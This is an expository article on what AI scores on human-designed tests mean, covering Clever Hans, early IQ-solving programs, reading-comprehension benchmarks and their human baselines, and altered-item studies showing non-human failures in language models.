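# Human tests taken by machines: high scores and non-human failures

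## What a test made for people assumes about who takes it

Since the 1960s, researchers have given computer programs tests that psychologists, teachers and examining boards wrote for people, such as intelligence tests, reading exercises, licensing exams, school mathematics and personality questionnaires. The programs have often matched or beaten human scores. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is a language model, a program that learns from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. OpenAI's technical report compared its results on admission tests such as the SAT and the GRE with the distribution of human scores, and the reports on Llama 3 and Claude 3 contain similar comparisons, as Sühr, Dorner and colleagues point out in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025).

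Many programs with high scores on human tests have also made mistakes that would be baffling in a person with the same score. The value of such a score depends on how the test works for people and how much of that applies to a machine.

### From a few questions to a wide ability

A law exam asks a few hundred questions at most, but it is meant to measure legal competence in general. The general ability or trait that a test is meant to measure is called its *construct*. Other examples are reading comprehension and extraversion. Nobody can observe a construct directly, so examiners infer it from a small sample of answers.

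Jeremy Roschelle, a learning scientist, describes in Communications of the ACM how test makers support that inference. They write a large bank of candidate questions, or items, and ask a sample of students to try them. They use a statistical method called item response theory to measure how well each item separates stronger students from weaker ones, and discard the items that fail to do so. Then they compare results on the new test with other measures of the same people's performance. If the results correlate, the test makers have some evidence that scores on these particular items reflect the wider ability.

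A test's *norm population* is the group of people its makers use to try it out and calibrate its scores. Sühr and colleagues trace this process for a questionnaire on the "Big Five", a theory that describes personality along five dimensions. The makers write items that should vary with each trait, give them to a sample of English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89, and estimate how closely each item follows its trait. They revise the items and repeat the process until the fit is good enough. A score then has a meaning for a new person from that population, but not necessarily for anyone else, which is why nobody gives the SAT to small children.

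Shepard (2016) quotes the definition of *validity* that the American professional bodies settled on: "the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretations of test scores" for a proposed use. So an exam can be valid for one use and one group but not for another. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) sorts the evidence into several kinds, including content (the tasks cover all the important aspects of the ability), prediction (the score forecasts later performance) and convergence (the score agrees with other tests of similar things).

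For a human test, all of this evidence comes from people. Roschelle argues that item response theory therefore guarantees nothing about other takers. Sühr and colleagues compare giving such a test to a machine with strapping a heart rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may return a number, but nobody would take a zero to mean that the robot had died. The researchers see two separate problems. The test may lack measurement invariance, meaning that its items relate to the underlying trait differently in machines than in people. Or machines may have no counterpart to the trait, which psychologists abstracted from human lives.

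The paper calls it an "ontological error" to read such a score as a measurement of the human trait. That is a little stronger than necessary, because an inference that lacks evidence can still be true. A model that passes a law exam may know a good deal of law. Sühr and colleagues also grant that a shared set of questions remains useful for ranking models.

Artificial intelligence researchers use tests called benchmarks, which are mostly fixed sets of questions with known answers. Often there is no good evidence that these tests measure the intended ability even in people. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models found that more than half used a contested definition of the ability being tested or none at all, and that a little under half came with no argument or data for their validity. Models are usually compared with a *human baseline*, the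 score of a stated group of people on the same test. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes "superhuman" performance as a score above average human accuracy on those questions. In 2024, *Nature* ran a headline saying that AI now beats humans at basic tasks. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell replied, in *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, that beating people on a benchmark named after an ability is different from beating them at the ability.

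Mitchell lists ways a machine can score well on a test without having the ability it is meant to measure. One is *contamination*, the presence of test items, or near copies of them, in a model's training data. Another is the *shortcut*, a feature that correlates with the right answer on the test and lets a system answer without the ability. In one of her examples, a program that had learned to identify malignant skin cancers in photographs used the presence of a ruler as an important cue, because photographs of harmless growths were less likely to include one.

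In the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a human judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and decides which is which. A machine's success depends on the judge's decision, and the test does not score any ability.

### Clever Hans

The model for checking a suspiciously good test-taker comes from the case of Hans, a horse owned by a Mr von Osten in Berlin. In 1904 Hans was famous for answering questions by tapping a hoof, and he appeared to add, read, tell the time and recognise musical notes. An inquiry that included the psychologist Carl Stumpf found no tricks of the usual sort, and Hans could perform without his owner. This ruled out fraud, and many people thought it settled the matter.

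In *Clever Hans*, Oskar Pfungst describes testing the horse in a canvas tent in von Osten's courtyard. In some trials, the questioner did not know the answer, and an assistant held up number cards so that only Hans could see them. Hans tapped the right number in 8% of these 49 trials, compared with 98% of the 42 trials in which the questioner knew the number. Pfungst alternated the two kinds of trial so that tiredness or sulking could not explain the failures. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could know the sum. He got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when the men also knew the answer.

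The horse Clever Hans tapped 14 when shown an 8 and 17 when shown a 10. When shown seven balls on a counting frame, he once tapped nine and later fourteen. Pfungst observed that miscounting could not explain such errors.

For the next control, Pfungst fitted Hans with large blinders and had the questioner stand where the horse could hear but not see him. Hans got two of 35 answers right (6%). When the questioner stepped into view, Hans got 89% of 56 answers right. (Retellings sometimes misattribute these percentages to a test of what the questioner knew.) Hans wore the blinders in both conditions, so discomfort from them could not explain the failures.

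Two flaws in the tests of Hans, the horse, have modern parallels. An earlier pair of blinders was too small, and in 39 of 108 trials nobody could tell whether Hans had looked around the edge. He was right in 72% of those trials, and observers who counted them as trials in which he could not see concluded that he needed no visual sign. In a test on the days of the week, Hans got 4 of 14 answers right while his keeper, who knew the days in question, was standing nearby. When the dates were more remote, the keeper did not know the days and Hans could not give them.

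Pfungst found the sign by watching von Osten. When the taps reached the expected number, the questioner's head jerked upward very slightly, without his knowledge, and the horse stopped. Pfungst then played the horse's part in a laboratory, tapping with his hand while 25 people each thought of numbers. All but two made the same kind of head movement, which was seldom as large as a millimetre. He could often tell the number. At first he also made the horse's mistakes, such as stopping at 4 when the person had thought of 8, so these strange errors came from relying on head movements to find the answer.

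In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the written version of a talk at a 2025 machine-learning conference, Mitchell holds up Pfungst's work as the example to follow. She complains that researchers who study animals and infants routinely design experiments to rule out other ways of getting the right answer, but people who evaluate AI rarely do. The nearest equivalent for a written exam is the *altered-item test*, which repeats the exam with items changed in ways that should not trouble someone who has the ability. A test-taker who relied on a shortcut or a memorised answer may fail the changed items.

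### What a pass is worth

How strongly a pass indicates competence depends on how often people pass without being competent. Suppose that 1,000 people take an exam and 500 of them are competent. If 90% of the competent people pass and 10% of the others do, 450 competent people and 50 others pass. Someone who knows only that a candidate passed can then be 90% confident that the candidate is competent.

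If 70% of the incompetent half can get the right answers some other way, such as from a leaked paper or a cue in the wording, 350 of them pass. Competent people still account for 450 of the passes, now out of 800, so someone who passes has a 56% probability of being competent, compared with 50% before the exam. The questions and the competent candidates' results haven't changed, but passing has become almost uninformative.

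Test makers try out their items on people and discard those that people without the ability get right. This keeps the pass rate low among such people, whose behavior test makers roughly know. Nobody starts out knowing the equivalent rate for machines. An exam made for people works on machines only if machines misunderstand things in the ways people do.

The 56% is not an estimate for any real system. The example also treats test takers as drawn from a population, but it is unclear what population a language model comes from. Sühr and colleagues list as an open problem whether to treat a model as an individual or as a whole population. Even so, a pass is weaker evidence of the ability when there are more ways to pass without it.

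### Three forms of non-human failure

A *non-human failure* is a pattern of errors that people with a comparable test score do not show. It can take three forms.

The most familiar non-human failure is an error after a change that people ignore. A pupil who can work out how many apples Anna has left can do the same sum about Omar's pears. Lin (2024), in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, reports that language models' answers can shift with seemingly trivial changes of wording that human speakers tolerate.

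Some combinations of answers never come from a person, although each answer on its own might. An example would be a candidate who repeatedly states a rule perfectly and then breaks it in the next line. A possible case comes from *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 12 models for help with impossible plans, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and included numbers that invited calculation. Two of the models, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2, went along with the plan 86.2% and 81.8% of the time even after explicitly recognising what was wrong with it.

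In the remaining form of non-human failure, machines fail items that people find easy but pass items that people find hard. This happens when the order of items by *item difficulty*, meaning how often a given group gets an item wrong, differs between machines and people. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of word puzzles, found that models missed "data", "toon" and "papa" more than 92% of the time, although people found these words easy and the models plainly had them in their vocabulary.

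Scores that stay flat across difficulty levels can be as informative as scores that reverse the expected order. For *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), five French speakers answered quiz questions on the six topics that models found easiest and the six they found hardest. The people's scores fell gradually from beginner to expert questions. On unfamiliar topics, the models scored close to guessing at every level. Five people is a small group, but this difference in how scores change with difficulty does not depend much on their exact scores.

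### Why the claim needs people

Each of these descriptions refers to people, so human performance needs to be measured too. Suppose the 800 candidates who passed the invented exam take an altered version, which 90% of the competent candidates and 10% of the others pass. Those who fail include 45 competent candidates and 315 others, so failing is strong evidence against competence. But if the alteration makes the questions harder for everyone, and only half of the competent candidates pass, then 225 of them fail alongside the 315 others, and 42% of those who fail are competent. The machine's score alone can't distinguish these situations. That requires human results on the altered items, just as the experiment with the horse required trials in which it wore blinders but could still see the questioner.

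Guessing how people would do on a test is a poor substitute for testing them. In 2026 a puzzle was often cited as proof that language models lack common sense: the car wash is 50 metres away, so should one walk or drive there to wash the car? Many models recommended walking, which leaves the car at home. For *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, a comparison by the software company Opper, the polling platform Rapidata asked 10,000 people the same question, with only the two answers to choose from. Of the respondents, 71.5% chose "drive". That was better than 48 of the 53 models, but more than a quarter of the people made the supposedly inhuman mistake. This is a company's poll, and some respondents may have clicked without reading. Even so, the difference it found between people and most models was in how often they made the mistake.

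The same caution applies to Wu and colleagues' larger collection of such questions. The best of the 12 models they tested avoided the trap in 54.8% of 1,145 items. The researchers kept items because a strong model had failed on them, and they state that the collection exposes weaknesses but does not estimate how often these occur in everyday use. Calling the failures non-human would require people's answers to the same items.

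Where researchers do have human data, the items that are hard for models often only partly match those that are hard for people. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, models generally did better on the items that more people solved. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 items that all three human judgments had missed, and researchers who inspected those items found no single cause. A model can thus depart from the human pattern by doing better than people. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) found the same with some difficult sentence structures, where the stronger models differed most from people because they outperformed them.

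Scoring answers only as right or wrong can also hide differences in how people and machines fail. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) compared people with aphasia, an impairment of language after brain damage, with a deliberately perturbed LLaVA model on a 175-item naming test. On seven of the ten items the patients found hardest, their most common error was a string of sounds that isn't a word. The model mostly gave no answer or a wrong word related in meaning. On the ten easiest items, the patients and the model made similar errors. Finding this difference required a record of what each patient said for each item.

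Five questions therefore arise whenever a machine does well on a human test:

1. What does the test assume about its taker?
2. What did the machine score, and against which people?
3. How did it fail?
4. Did anyone give people the same changed or additional items?
5. Do later systems still fail in that way?

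## Intelligence tests and reading tests passed by earlier programs, 1963 to 2021

Most early programs that took human tests could handle only one kind of test, or even one kind of question. In *Computer Models Solving Intelligence Test Problems*, Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues surveyed about thirty programs that attempted intelligence-test problems. The earliest are from 1963, when Thomas Evans wrote a program for geometric analogies and Herbert Simon and Kenneth Kotovsky wrote one that continued series of letters.

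### ANALOGY

A geometric analogy problem consists of three drawings, A, B and C, and several numbered answers. The task is to pick the answer that relates to C as B relates to A. College admission tests included such problems because many people thought that solving them took considerable intelligence. *A Heuristic Program to Solve Geometric-Analogy Problems* (Evans, 1964) describes ANALOGY, a program that solved many of them.

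The test requires sight, which ANALOGY lacked, so Evans wrote out each drawing by hand as a list of coordinates for its lines and curves. He expected that a scanner and a fairly simple program could take over this job.

In one of his worked examples, drawing A is a triangle with a small rectangle inside it and a dot above it. In B the dot has gone and the rectangle is to the left of the triangle. C is a Z inside another closed shape, again with a dot above. ANALOGY proceeded as follows:

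1. It split each drawing into separate parts.
2. It worked out how the parts were related. To decide whether the rectangle was inside the triangle, for instance, it drew a line from the rectangle to the edge of the field and counted how often the line crossed the triangle. An odd number meant "inside". It also checked which parts were copies of each other after turning, resizing or reflection.
3. It matched the parts of A with those of B and wrote down a rule: remove the dot, keep the other two parts, and put the inner one to the left of the outer one.
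4. It matched C with each of the five answers and discarded those where the number of removed or kept parts was different. Answer 1 still had all three parts and answer 5 had only the Z, so both went.
5. For each remaining answer, it deleted details from the rule until the rule fitted both the change from A to B and the change from C to that answer. There were two ways of pairing the parts of A with those of C, which made six weakened rules for three answers.
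6. It chose the answer whose rule had lost the least detail.

The program chose answer 2, in which the Z was to the left of the outer shape. The rule for this answer had to omit the fact that the two remaining parts were a rectangle and a triangle, but it kept the change of position. In answer 3 the Z was still inside, so its rule had to omit the change of position too. Everyone Evans had consulted also chose answer 2.

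ANALOGY never took a whole test. Evans estimated that it could solve between 15 and 20 of the 30 problems on the American Council on Education's tests, where the median score ranged from 17 for 9th graders to 20 for 12th graders. He thought improvements he had already planned would raise its score to about 25.

Evans printed one problem on which the program disagreed with most people, choosing answer 3 where they preferred 5. He also reported that it could not yet separate an overlapping triangle and rectangle unless one of them appeared on its own in another drawing of the same problem. He did not report how often people fail on overlapping figures, so there is no basis for calling this failure non-human. In one informal test of an altered item, Evans replaced a large circle in the correct answer with a large square, and ANALOGY still reached that answer by finding a different rule.

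### An average IQ from 960 lines of code

In 2003, Sanghi and Dowe reported in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* that a Perl program of about 960 lines, written as a student project, scored around the human average on several complete IQ tests. They gave its results on twelve tests taken from books and websites.

| Test | Program's score | Stated human average |
|---|---|---|
| A.C.E. | 108 | 100 |
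| Eight tests by Hans Eysenck | 95 to 112.5 | 90–110 |
| Testedich.de | 84 | 100 |
| A Norwegian test | 60 | 100 |
| I.Q. Test Labs | 59 | 80–120 |

The average over all twelve was 96.27. Sanghi and Dowe had noticed that IQ tests reuse a small number of question formats. They list nine, of which the program handled two. One was "What comes next in the sequence?", for numbers or letters. The program compared the sequence with a few standard types, such as a constant difference (7 10 13 16), a constant ratio (3 6 12 24) or the Fibonacci series, and calculated the next term. The other was word completion, such as finding two letters that finish a word beginning with "wi" and start one ending in "nt". The program searched a word list until it found an answer that fitted, such as "de" for "wide" and "dent". Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, add that the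 list had 25,143 words and that the project took a quarter of a semester. They also say the program could fill a gap in the middle of a sequence, although the 2003 paper describes that part as not yet written.

For the other formats, such as picture puzzles, directions and odd-one-out questions, the program received the average score for a random guess, which is a quarter of a point when there are four options. This is less generous than it sounds, since a person can guess too, but it means that a program may score 107 without answering most types of question. A score of 100 requires only as many right answers as an average person gives, so a program that specializes in number series can reach it on a test that has plenty of them.

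Sanghi and Dowe also reformatted most questions before entering them. The word puzzle above, printed as "wi..nt", had to become "2-wi-nt". They acknowledge that a small change in a question's format would make the program fail. Nobody tested people on reworded questions, but it seems safe to guess that someone who can continue 1 2 3 4 5 in a "sequence" can also do it in a "series". The program did well on tests with mathematical questions and badly on tests that needed general knowledge or an understanding of language. Sanghi and Dowe write that people often show the opposite pattern, but they give no human data for this, and it isn't clear how carefully anyone had calibrated these tests on people.

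### A verbal test for young children

Next, Ohlsson, Sloan and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring an Artificial Intelligence System's Performance on a Verbal IQ Test*, gave ConceptNet 4 the verbal part of the Wechsler Preschool and Primary Scale of Intelligence. This is a commercial test for children aged about four to seven, which psychologists use to check for delays in development. It was well calibrated, with a norm population that included some 1,700 American children. ConceptNet 4 is a database of everyday facts that volunteers had entered over the web. Each fact links two concepts by one of about twenty relations, as in "a fawn is a deer". The verbal questions are open-ended, so guessing would not have helped much.

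The researchers wrote under 500 lines of code to turn questions into searches. For "Why do we put on sunscreen in summer?", the code classified this as a why-question, reduced it to the concepts "put sunscreen" and "summer", and searched for the concept most strongly associated with both through a suitable relation, such as "causes" or "used for". The top answer was "used for box".

On the real test, ConceptNet's verbal IQ was 100 when it was scored as a four-year-old, 88 as a five-year-old and 72 as a seven-year-old. A child's age decides which norms apply, but a database has no comparable age, so the IQ depended on an arbitrary choice. Examiners may also choose, within limits, which three of the five verbal subtests to combine, and that choice could put ConceptNet anywhere from the 21st to the 79th percentile of four-year-olds.

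Each subtest has an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. By the norms for age four, ConceptNet scored 13 on vocabulary and 13 on similarities, where the child says what two things have in common. It scored 10 on information, but only 7 on comprehension, which consists mostly of why-questions, and 7 on word reasoning, where the child guesses a thing from clues. A gap of two standard deviations is large, but it does not by itself rule out that a child produced the scores. The similarities score was also sensitive to small changes in ConceptNet, since an earlier version with about 5% fewer concepts had scored 19.

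ConceptNet's wrong answers were often strange. The Wechsler questions are secret, so the researchers published examples they had made up. One example gave three clues for "lion": the male has a mane, it lives in Africa, and it is a big yellowish-brown cat. ConceptNet's five best answers were dog, farm, creature, home and cat. Asked where food goes when you swallow it, the system answered "refrigerator". Asked what a saw is for, it answered that an eye is used to see, because the software had reduced "saw" to the verb "see". At one stage it answered "blue" to almost every question about colour, which the researchers didn't notice at first because they had started by asking about the sky. They then wrote a special routine for colours.

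Ohlsson and colleagues judge that many of these mistakes are unlike those of children, and they reject the conclusion that ConceptNet has the verbal abilities of a four-year-old. There is some reason to trust their judgment, since one of them is a psychologist and the official scoring guide includes long lists of typical wrong answers. But the case for a non-human failure, though good, is informal, because no children answered the made-up questions and the researchers did not publish how many of ConceptNet's errors on the real test were childlike.

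### Should machines take IQ tests?

By then there was a dispute about whether such scores meant anything. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, Bringsjord and Schimanski (2003) proposed that AI should largely consist of building machines that do well on tests of the mind, an approach they called "Psychometric AI". A machine would have to perform solidly on all established and validated tests of mental ability, including tests of creativity and mechanical skill. They thought the Turing test was too ambitious to guide engineers, whereas psychologists had already divided the mind into separate abilities and devised many smaller tests of them with clear results.

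An obvious objection is that a programmer can prepare a machine for any particular test. Bringsjord and Schimanski answered that this works only for narrow tests. The Wechsler test for adults includes questions about ordinary life, such as why car tyres are made of rubber, which are much harder to prepare for. They also expected a machine that could pass the established tests to be capable of many other things, and the dispute depends largely on that expectation. In people, results on different mental tests correlate, so a good score on one is some evidence about the others. Whether the correlation holds for machines is an empirical question, and the Perl program, with its two formats, suggested that it might not.

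The psychologist Douglas Detterman renewed the proposal in *A challenge to Watson* (2011), after IBM's program Watson had won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. He offered to have researchers on human intelligence write a new battery of tests that would give a computer an actual IQ. At the first level of the challenge, programmers could supply data and ways of organising it after the fact. At the second, they had to provide all the algorithms before the data, and the machine had to organise the information by itself, as people do. Detterman doubted that anyone would take up the challenge soon.

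Dowe and Hernández-Orallo replied that a student had already more or less done so. The Perl program had passed tests it had not seen beforehand, although its author knew the usual formats. They agreed with Detterman that IQ tests were a better yardstick than chess or quiz shows, but objected that the examiners would have to keep choosing questions that current machines could not answer. Websites do the same with CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that visitors must copy out to prove they are human. CAPTCHAs separate people from software for a while, but nobody thinks they measure intelligence. IQ questions chosen to defeat machines would have the same weakness, and would need replacing as software improved.

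Dowe and Hernández-Orallo also argued that there is no norm population of machines from which to measure item difficulty. They said that an "average machine" makes no sense, and that a programmer can write a machine that fails the easy questions and gets the difficult ones right. They therefore wanted tests whose difficulty follows from mathematics. One existing attempt, the C-test, used series of letters and rated the difficulty of each by the length of the shortest program that could generate it. People's scores on it correlated strongly with their IQ test scores. The Perl program also did slightly better than people on the C-test, which shows that a mathematical measure of difficulty does not prevent a specialised program from passing.

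François Chollet, then at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that when an engineer studies a type of IQ question, finds a method and codes it, the engineer has solved the test. The resulting program, he wrote, is "no more intelligent than the ink and paper" on which someone writes a proof. ANALOGY is one of his examples. A person who solves geometric analogies without practice must have worked out a method on the spot, which is why the score is informative about people, but ANALOGY got its method from Evans.

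The survey of about thirty programs supports this diagnosis. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found that many had part or most of the solution built in, and that very few attempted more than one kind of test. They warn that combining tests would not be enough, because a programmer could write a small program that recognises each type of question and passes it to the right specialised program.

Chollet's objection applies less well to ConceptNet. Its creators had probably never thought about a children's IQ test, and the researchers who tested it finished their code using their own questions before they tried the real ones. They wrote separate routines for each subtest and helped the system with why-questions and colours. But nobody had built in the answers, so the score depended more on what the program itself could do. That may be why ConceptNet's result looks so much less impressive than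 ANALOGY's.

### Reading tests and the human scores to beat

Developers can also prepare a program for a test by training it on data, without working out the answers. Chollet points out that training data can produce a high score on the chosen task but may do little for the program's performance on anything else. The reading tests of the late 2010s came with training data.

The best-known reading test is *SQuAD*, which Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues at Stanford published in 2016. It contains 107,785 questions that paid online workers wrote about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. The answer to each question is a stretch of text from the paragraph, as in many school comprehension exercises. Most of the questions were available for training, and the rest served as the test. Of the two scoring measures, exact match requires the same words as one of the reference answers, and F1 gives partial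 credit for overlapping words.

The human baseline came from the same crowdworkers. Each test question had at least three human answers, and the researchers treated the second as the "human" attempt and the others as the key. People scored 77.0% for exact match and 86.8% for F1. Most mismatches were about where an answer should begin or end, as with "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough", so the human score mainly measured how well crowdworkers agreed on the length of an answer.

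The official SQuAD ranking later listed human scores of 82.3% for exact match and 91.2% for F1. In January 2018, systems from Microsoft and Alibaba beat the human exact-match score by less than half a point, and newspapers reported that computers could now read better than people. That October, Google's language model BERT beat the human F1 score with 93.2%.

GLUE, which Wang, Singh and colleagues introduced in 2018, combined nine language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether one sentence follows from another. Nangia and Bowman's *Human vs. Muppet* (2019) added a human baseline. Crowdworkers who received brief instructions and 20 examples for each task averaged 87.1. Systems passed this score within months, but Nangia and Bowman had called it a conservative estimate because their workers were not experts and had hardly practised.

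The successor, SuperGLUE, appeared in 2019 with eight harder tasks. Its human baseline was 89.8, while the best BERT-based system its makers tried scored 71.5. In January 2021, Microsoft's DeBERTa reached 90.3. Chollet had already objected that such collections still measure skill at known tasks, because developers can train for each task in advance.

### The wrong quarterback

SQuAD is based on the assumption that someone who finds the right words in a paragraph has understood it. Jia and Liang tested this assumption in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017) by adding to the end of each paragraph a sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it.

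One question was about the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. The paragraph made clear that this was John Elway. To write the distracting sentence, a program changed the names and numbers in the question, so that "Super Bowl XXXIII" became "Champ Bowl XXXIV". It then invented an answer of the right type and combined it with the changed question to make a statement, and crowdworkers corrected the grammar. The resulting sentence was about a quarterback called Jeff Dean who had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV. With this sentence added to the paragraph, a system that had answered "John Elway" answered "Jeff Dean" instead.

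When Jia and Liang added distracting sentences to the paragraphs, the average F1 of sixteen published systems fell from 75% to 36%. People's F1 fell from 92.6% to 79.5%, but this overstates the effect on them. The experiment tried several distracting sentences for each question and kept the worst result, so one careless answer counted as a failure. With a single randomly chosen sentence for each question, people scored 89.2%, a loss of 3.4 points, while the systems still lost more than 20 points on average.

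This was a non-human failure, since people's scores fell so little on the same items. The systems seem to have selected a passage that shared many words with the question and contained something of the right type, such as a person's name. On the original test, that shortcut usually led to the right answer.

### Sentences that share their words

In MNLI, one of the GLUE tasks, the taker reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen suspected that systems were relying on shared words here too. In MNLI's training data, they looked at pairs in which every word of the second sentence also appeared in the first. The second sentence followed from the first in 2,158 of these pairs and did not in 261, so a system that always answered "yes" to them would have been right about 89% of the time.

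*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy and colleagues, 2019) introduced HANS, a test of 30,000 sentence pairs in which assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words is right exactly half the time. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor", and "The doctor near the actor danced" does not imply "The actor danced". McCoy and colleagues tested four systems trained on MNLI, including BERT, which got about 84% of ordinary MNLI items right. On HANS, the systems were nearly always right when the second sentence followed from the first. When it did not, they mostly scored far below the 50% expected from guessing, and often close to zero.

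The 95 crowdworkers who tried a sample of HANS averaged 76%, compared with the 92% that Nangia and Bowman had measured for people on MNLI. Three linguists averaged 97%. Most of the machines scored not much above 50% overall, and judging by those scores alone, difficult sentences could have accounted for some of the gap between machines and people. But McCoy and colleagues also reported that the crowdworkers were right about equally often when the second sentence followed from the first (75%) and when it did not (77%), whereas nearly all the machines' mistakes were "yes" answers prompted by shared words. This pattern of errors is better evidence of a non-human failure than the difference in scores.

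McCoy, Min and Linzen later found that MNLI scores could not distinguish systems that relied on the shortcut from systems that relied on it less. For *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2020), they trained BERT on MNLI 100 times, varying only the random elements of training. All 100 versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, but their scores ranged from 0% to 66.2% on HANS items that swap the two nouns, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor".

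Adding training examples with subject and object reversed partly fixed this failure. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (2020), by Min, McCoy and colleagues, reports that this raised BERT's accuracy on items testing word order from 28% to 73% without changing its MNLI score. Chollet's objection applies here too, because it is hard to know how much of the gain came from a better grasp of word order and how much from preparation for one type of question. These systems were trained separately for each task, so their failures are weak evidence about current language models, which learn from far more varied text.

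### How the human score was calculated

The claim that machines had overtaken people also depended on the human scores. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues found that people and machines had often not taken the same test of natural language understanding (NLU). For BoolQ, a SuperGLUE task with yes-or-no questions, the human score came from 100 questions and the machines' scores from all 3,245.

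If people's true accuracy on a task is 90%, their score on a sample of 100 questions will typically be off by about three points in either direction. An error of that size on one of the eight tasks moves the SuperGLUE average by almost 0.4 points, compared with DeBERTa's 0.5-point lead over people.

Tedeschi and colleagues also found errors in the answer keys. A system trained on thousands of items with the same kind of error can learn to reproduce it, while a careful person loses the point. The researchers criticised the lack of information about who the human test-takers were, how much they were paid and how much training they received. They also noted that the rankings compared the best machine with the average score of crowdworkers, although the best people might have done better.

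Some of the flaws favoured the humans. On several SuperGLUE tasks, the "human" answer was a majority vote among five workers, which tends to be more accurate than one person's answer. SQuAD's scoring favoured the machines. A machine's answer could match any of at least three reference answers, but the human answer had one fewer to match because it was itself taken from that set.

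## Analogies and abstract puzzles solved by language models

Chollet objected to IQ tests for machines because an engineer can work out a method beforehand and build it in. That objection is weaker for a language model that nobody has prepared for the test. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Webb, Holyoak and Lu gave four kinds of analogy problem to GPT-3, OpenAI's predecessor to GPT-4, without training it on any of them, and compared its answers with those of undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA).

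Psychologists value analogy problems because they are among the best measures of how well a person reasons about unfamiliar problems.

The first task was the digit matrix, a three-by-three grid with the last cell blank. If the rows are 2 5 6, 5 6 2 and 6 2 _, the missing digit is 5, because every row contains the same three digits. Webb and colleagues modelled these problems on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a long-established picture test, but wrote them from scratch so that they could not have been in GPT-3's training data. The second task used letter strings, with problems such as "if a b c d changes to a b c e, how should i j k l change?" The verbal problems had the form "hot is to cold as tall is to what?" In the story problems, GPT-3 had to pick which of two stories had the same pattern of cause and effect as a third.

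GPT-3 did better than the average of 40 students on every type of digit matrix. When test takers had to write the answer themselves, GPT-3's odds of being right were 1.88 times the students' odds, roughly the difference between 81% and 70% correct. One student solved every problem. GPT-3 also beat the average of 57 students on letter strings, mainly because of the simplest items, and it did well on verbal analogies. On story analogies, the students did better than both GPT-3 and GPT-4.

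GPT-3 also tended to fail on the types of problem that students often got wrong. Across problem types, its accuracy correlated with the students' at 0.39 for the matrices and 0.70 for the letter strings. Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had acquired a general ability to solve analogies, although nobody had trained it to do so.

### The same problems, altered

GPT-3 may have learned from similar material, since the web is full of alphabetical sequences. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, gave people and GPT-3 letter strings with a shuffled alphabet and with larger steps between the letters, and GPT-3 did substantially worse than people on nearly every type. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, then altered three of the four tasks, leaving out the verbal analogies, which they thought were easy for language models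 because of how the models represent words.

In the ordinary alphabet, a b c d becomes a b c e when the last letter moves one step along, so most people change i j k l to i j k m. Hodel and West's shuffled alphabet begins x y l k w b f z t n and ends p d i c s e. In this alphabet n comes straight after t, so changing b f z t to b f z n also moves the last letter one step along. By the same rule, p d i c becomes p d i s, because s comes straight after c. A test-taker who slipped back into the ordinary alphabet would answer p d i d.

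For the letter strings, Lewis and Mitchell used alphabets with 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters out of place, and others made entirely of symbols. They printed the alphabet with each problem. For the matrices, they either moved the blank to another cell or replaced the digits with symbols. For the stories, they reworded the right answer or changed the order of the two answers. They recruited 263 people online for the letter strings, 301 for the matrices and 245 for the stories.

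| Items | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest letter strings, all alphabets | 75.4% | 35.0% | 45.2% |
| Digit matrices, original | 71.5% | 81.3% | 81.0% |
| Digit matrices, blank moved | 77.1% | 48.0% | 47.7% |
| Digit matrices, symbols for digits | 70.4% | 79.0% | 79.2% |
| Stories, original | 78.3% | not tested | 86.1% |
| Stories, right answer reworded | 69.9% | not tested | 72.2% |

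On the simplest letter strings, people's accuracy stayed roughly level from one alphabet to another. The models' accuracy on the same items fell, most of all with symbols, which makes this a non-human failure. GPT-3, which averaged 48.8%, showed the same pattern.

The evidence is weaker for harder letter strings, where the second string has a further change, such as doubled letters or a reversed order. Most people get these items wrong, so the items don't distinguish people from models very well. People averaged only 36% with one further change and 26% with three, and symbols also lowered their accuracy.

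Moving the blank in a digit matrix lowered the models' scores by over 30 points but did not lower people's. GPT-4 located the blank correctly in all nine trials (GPT-3.5 did so in six), so it had not misread the layout. The models may do better when the blank is at the end because the answer is then the next item in the text, which is what a language model learns to predict, but Lewis and Mitchell did not test this explanation. Replacing the digits with symbols barely changed the scores of either models or people, so the models had not merely memorised sequences of digits.

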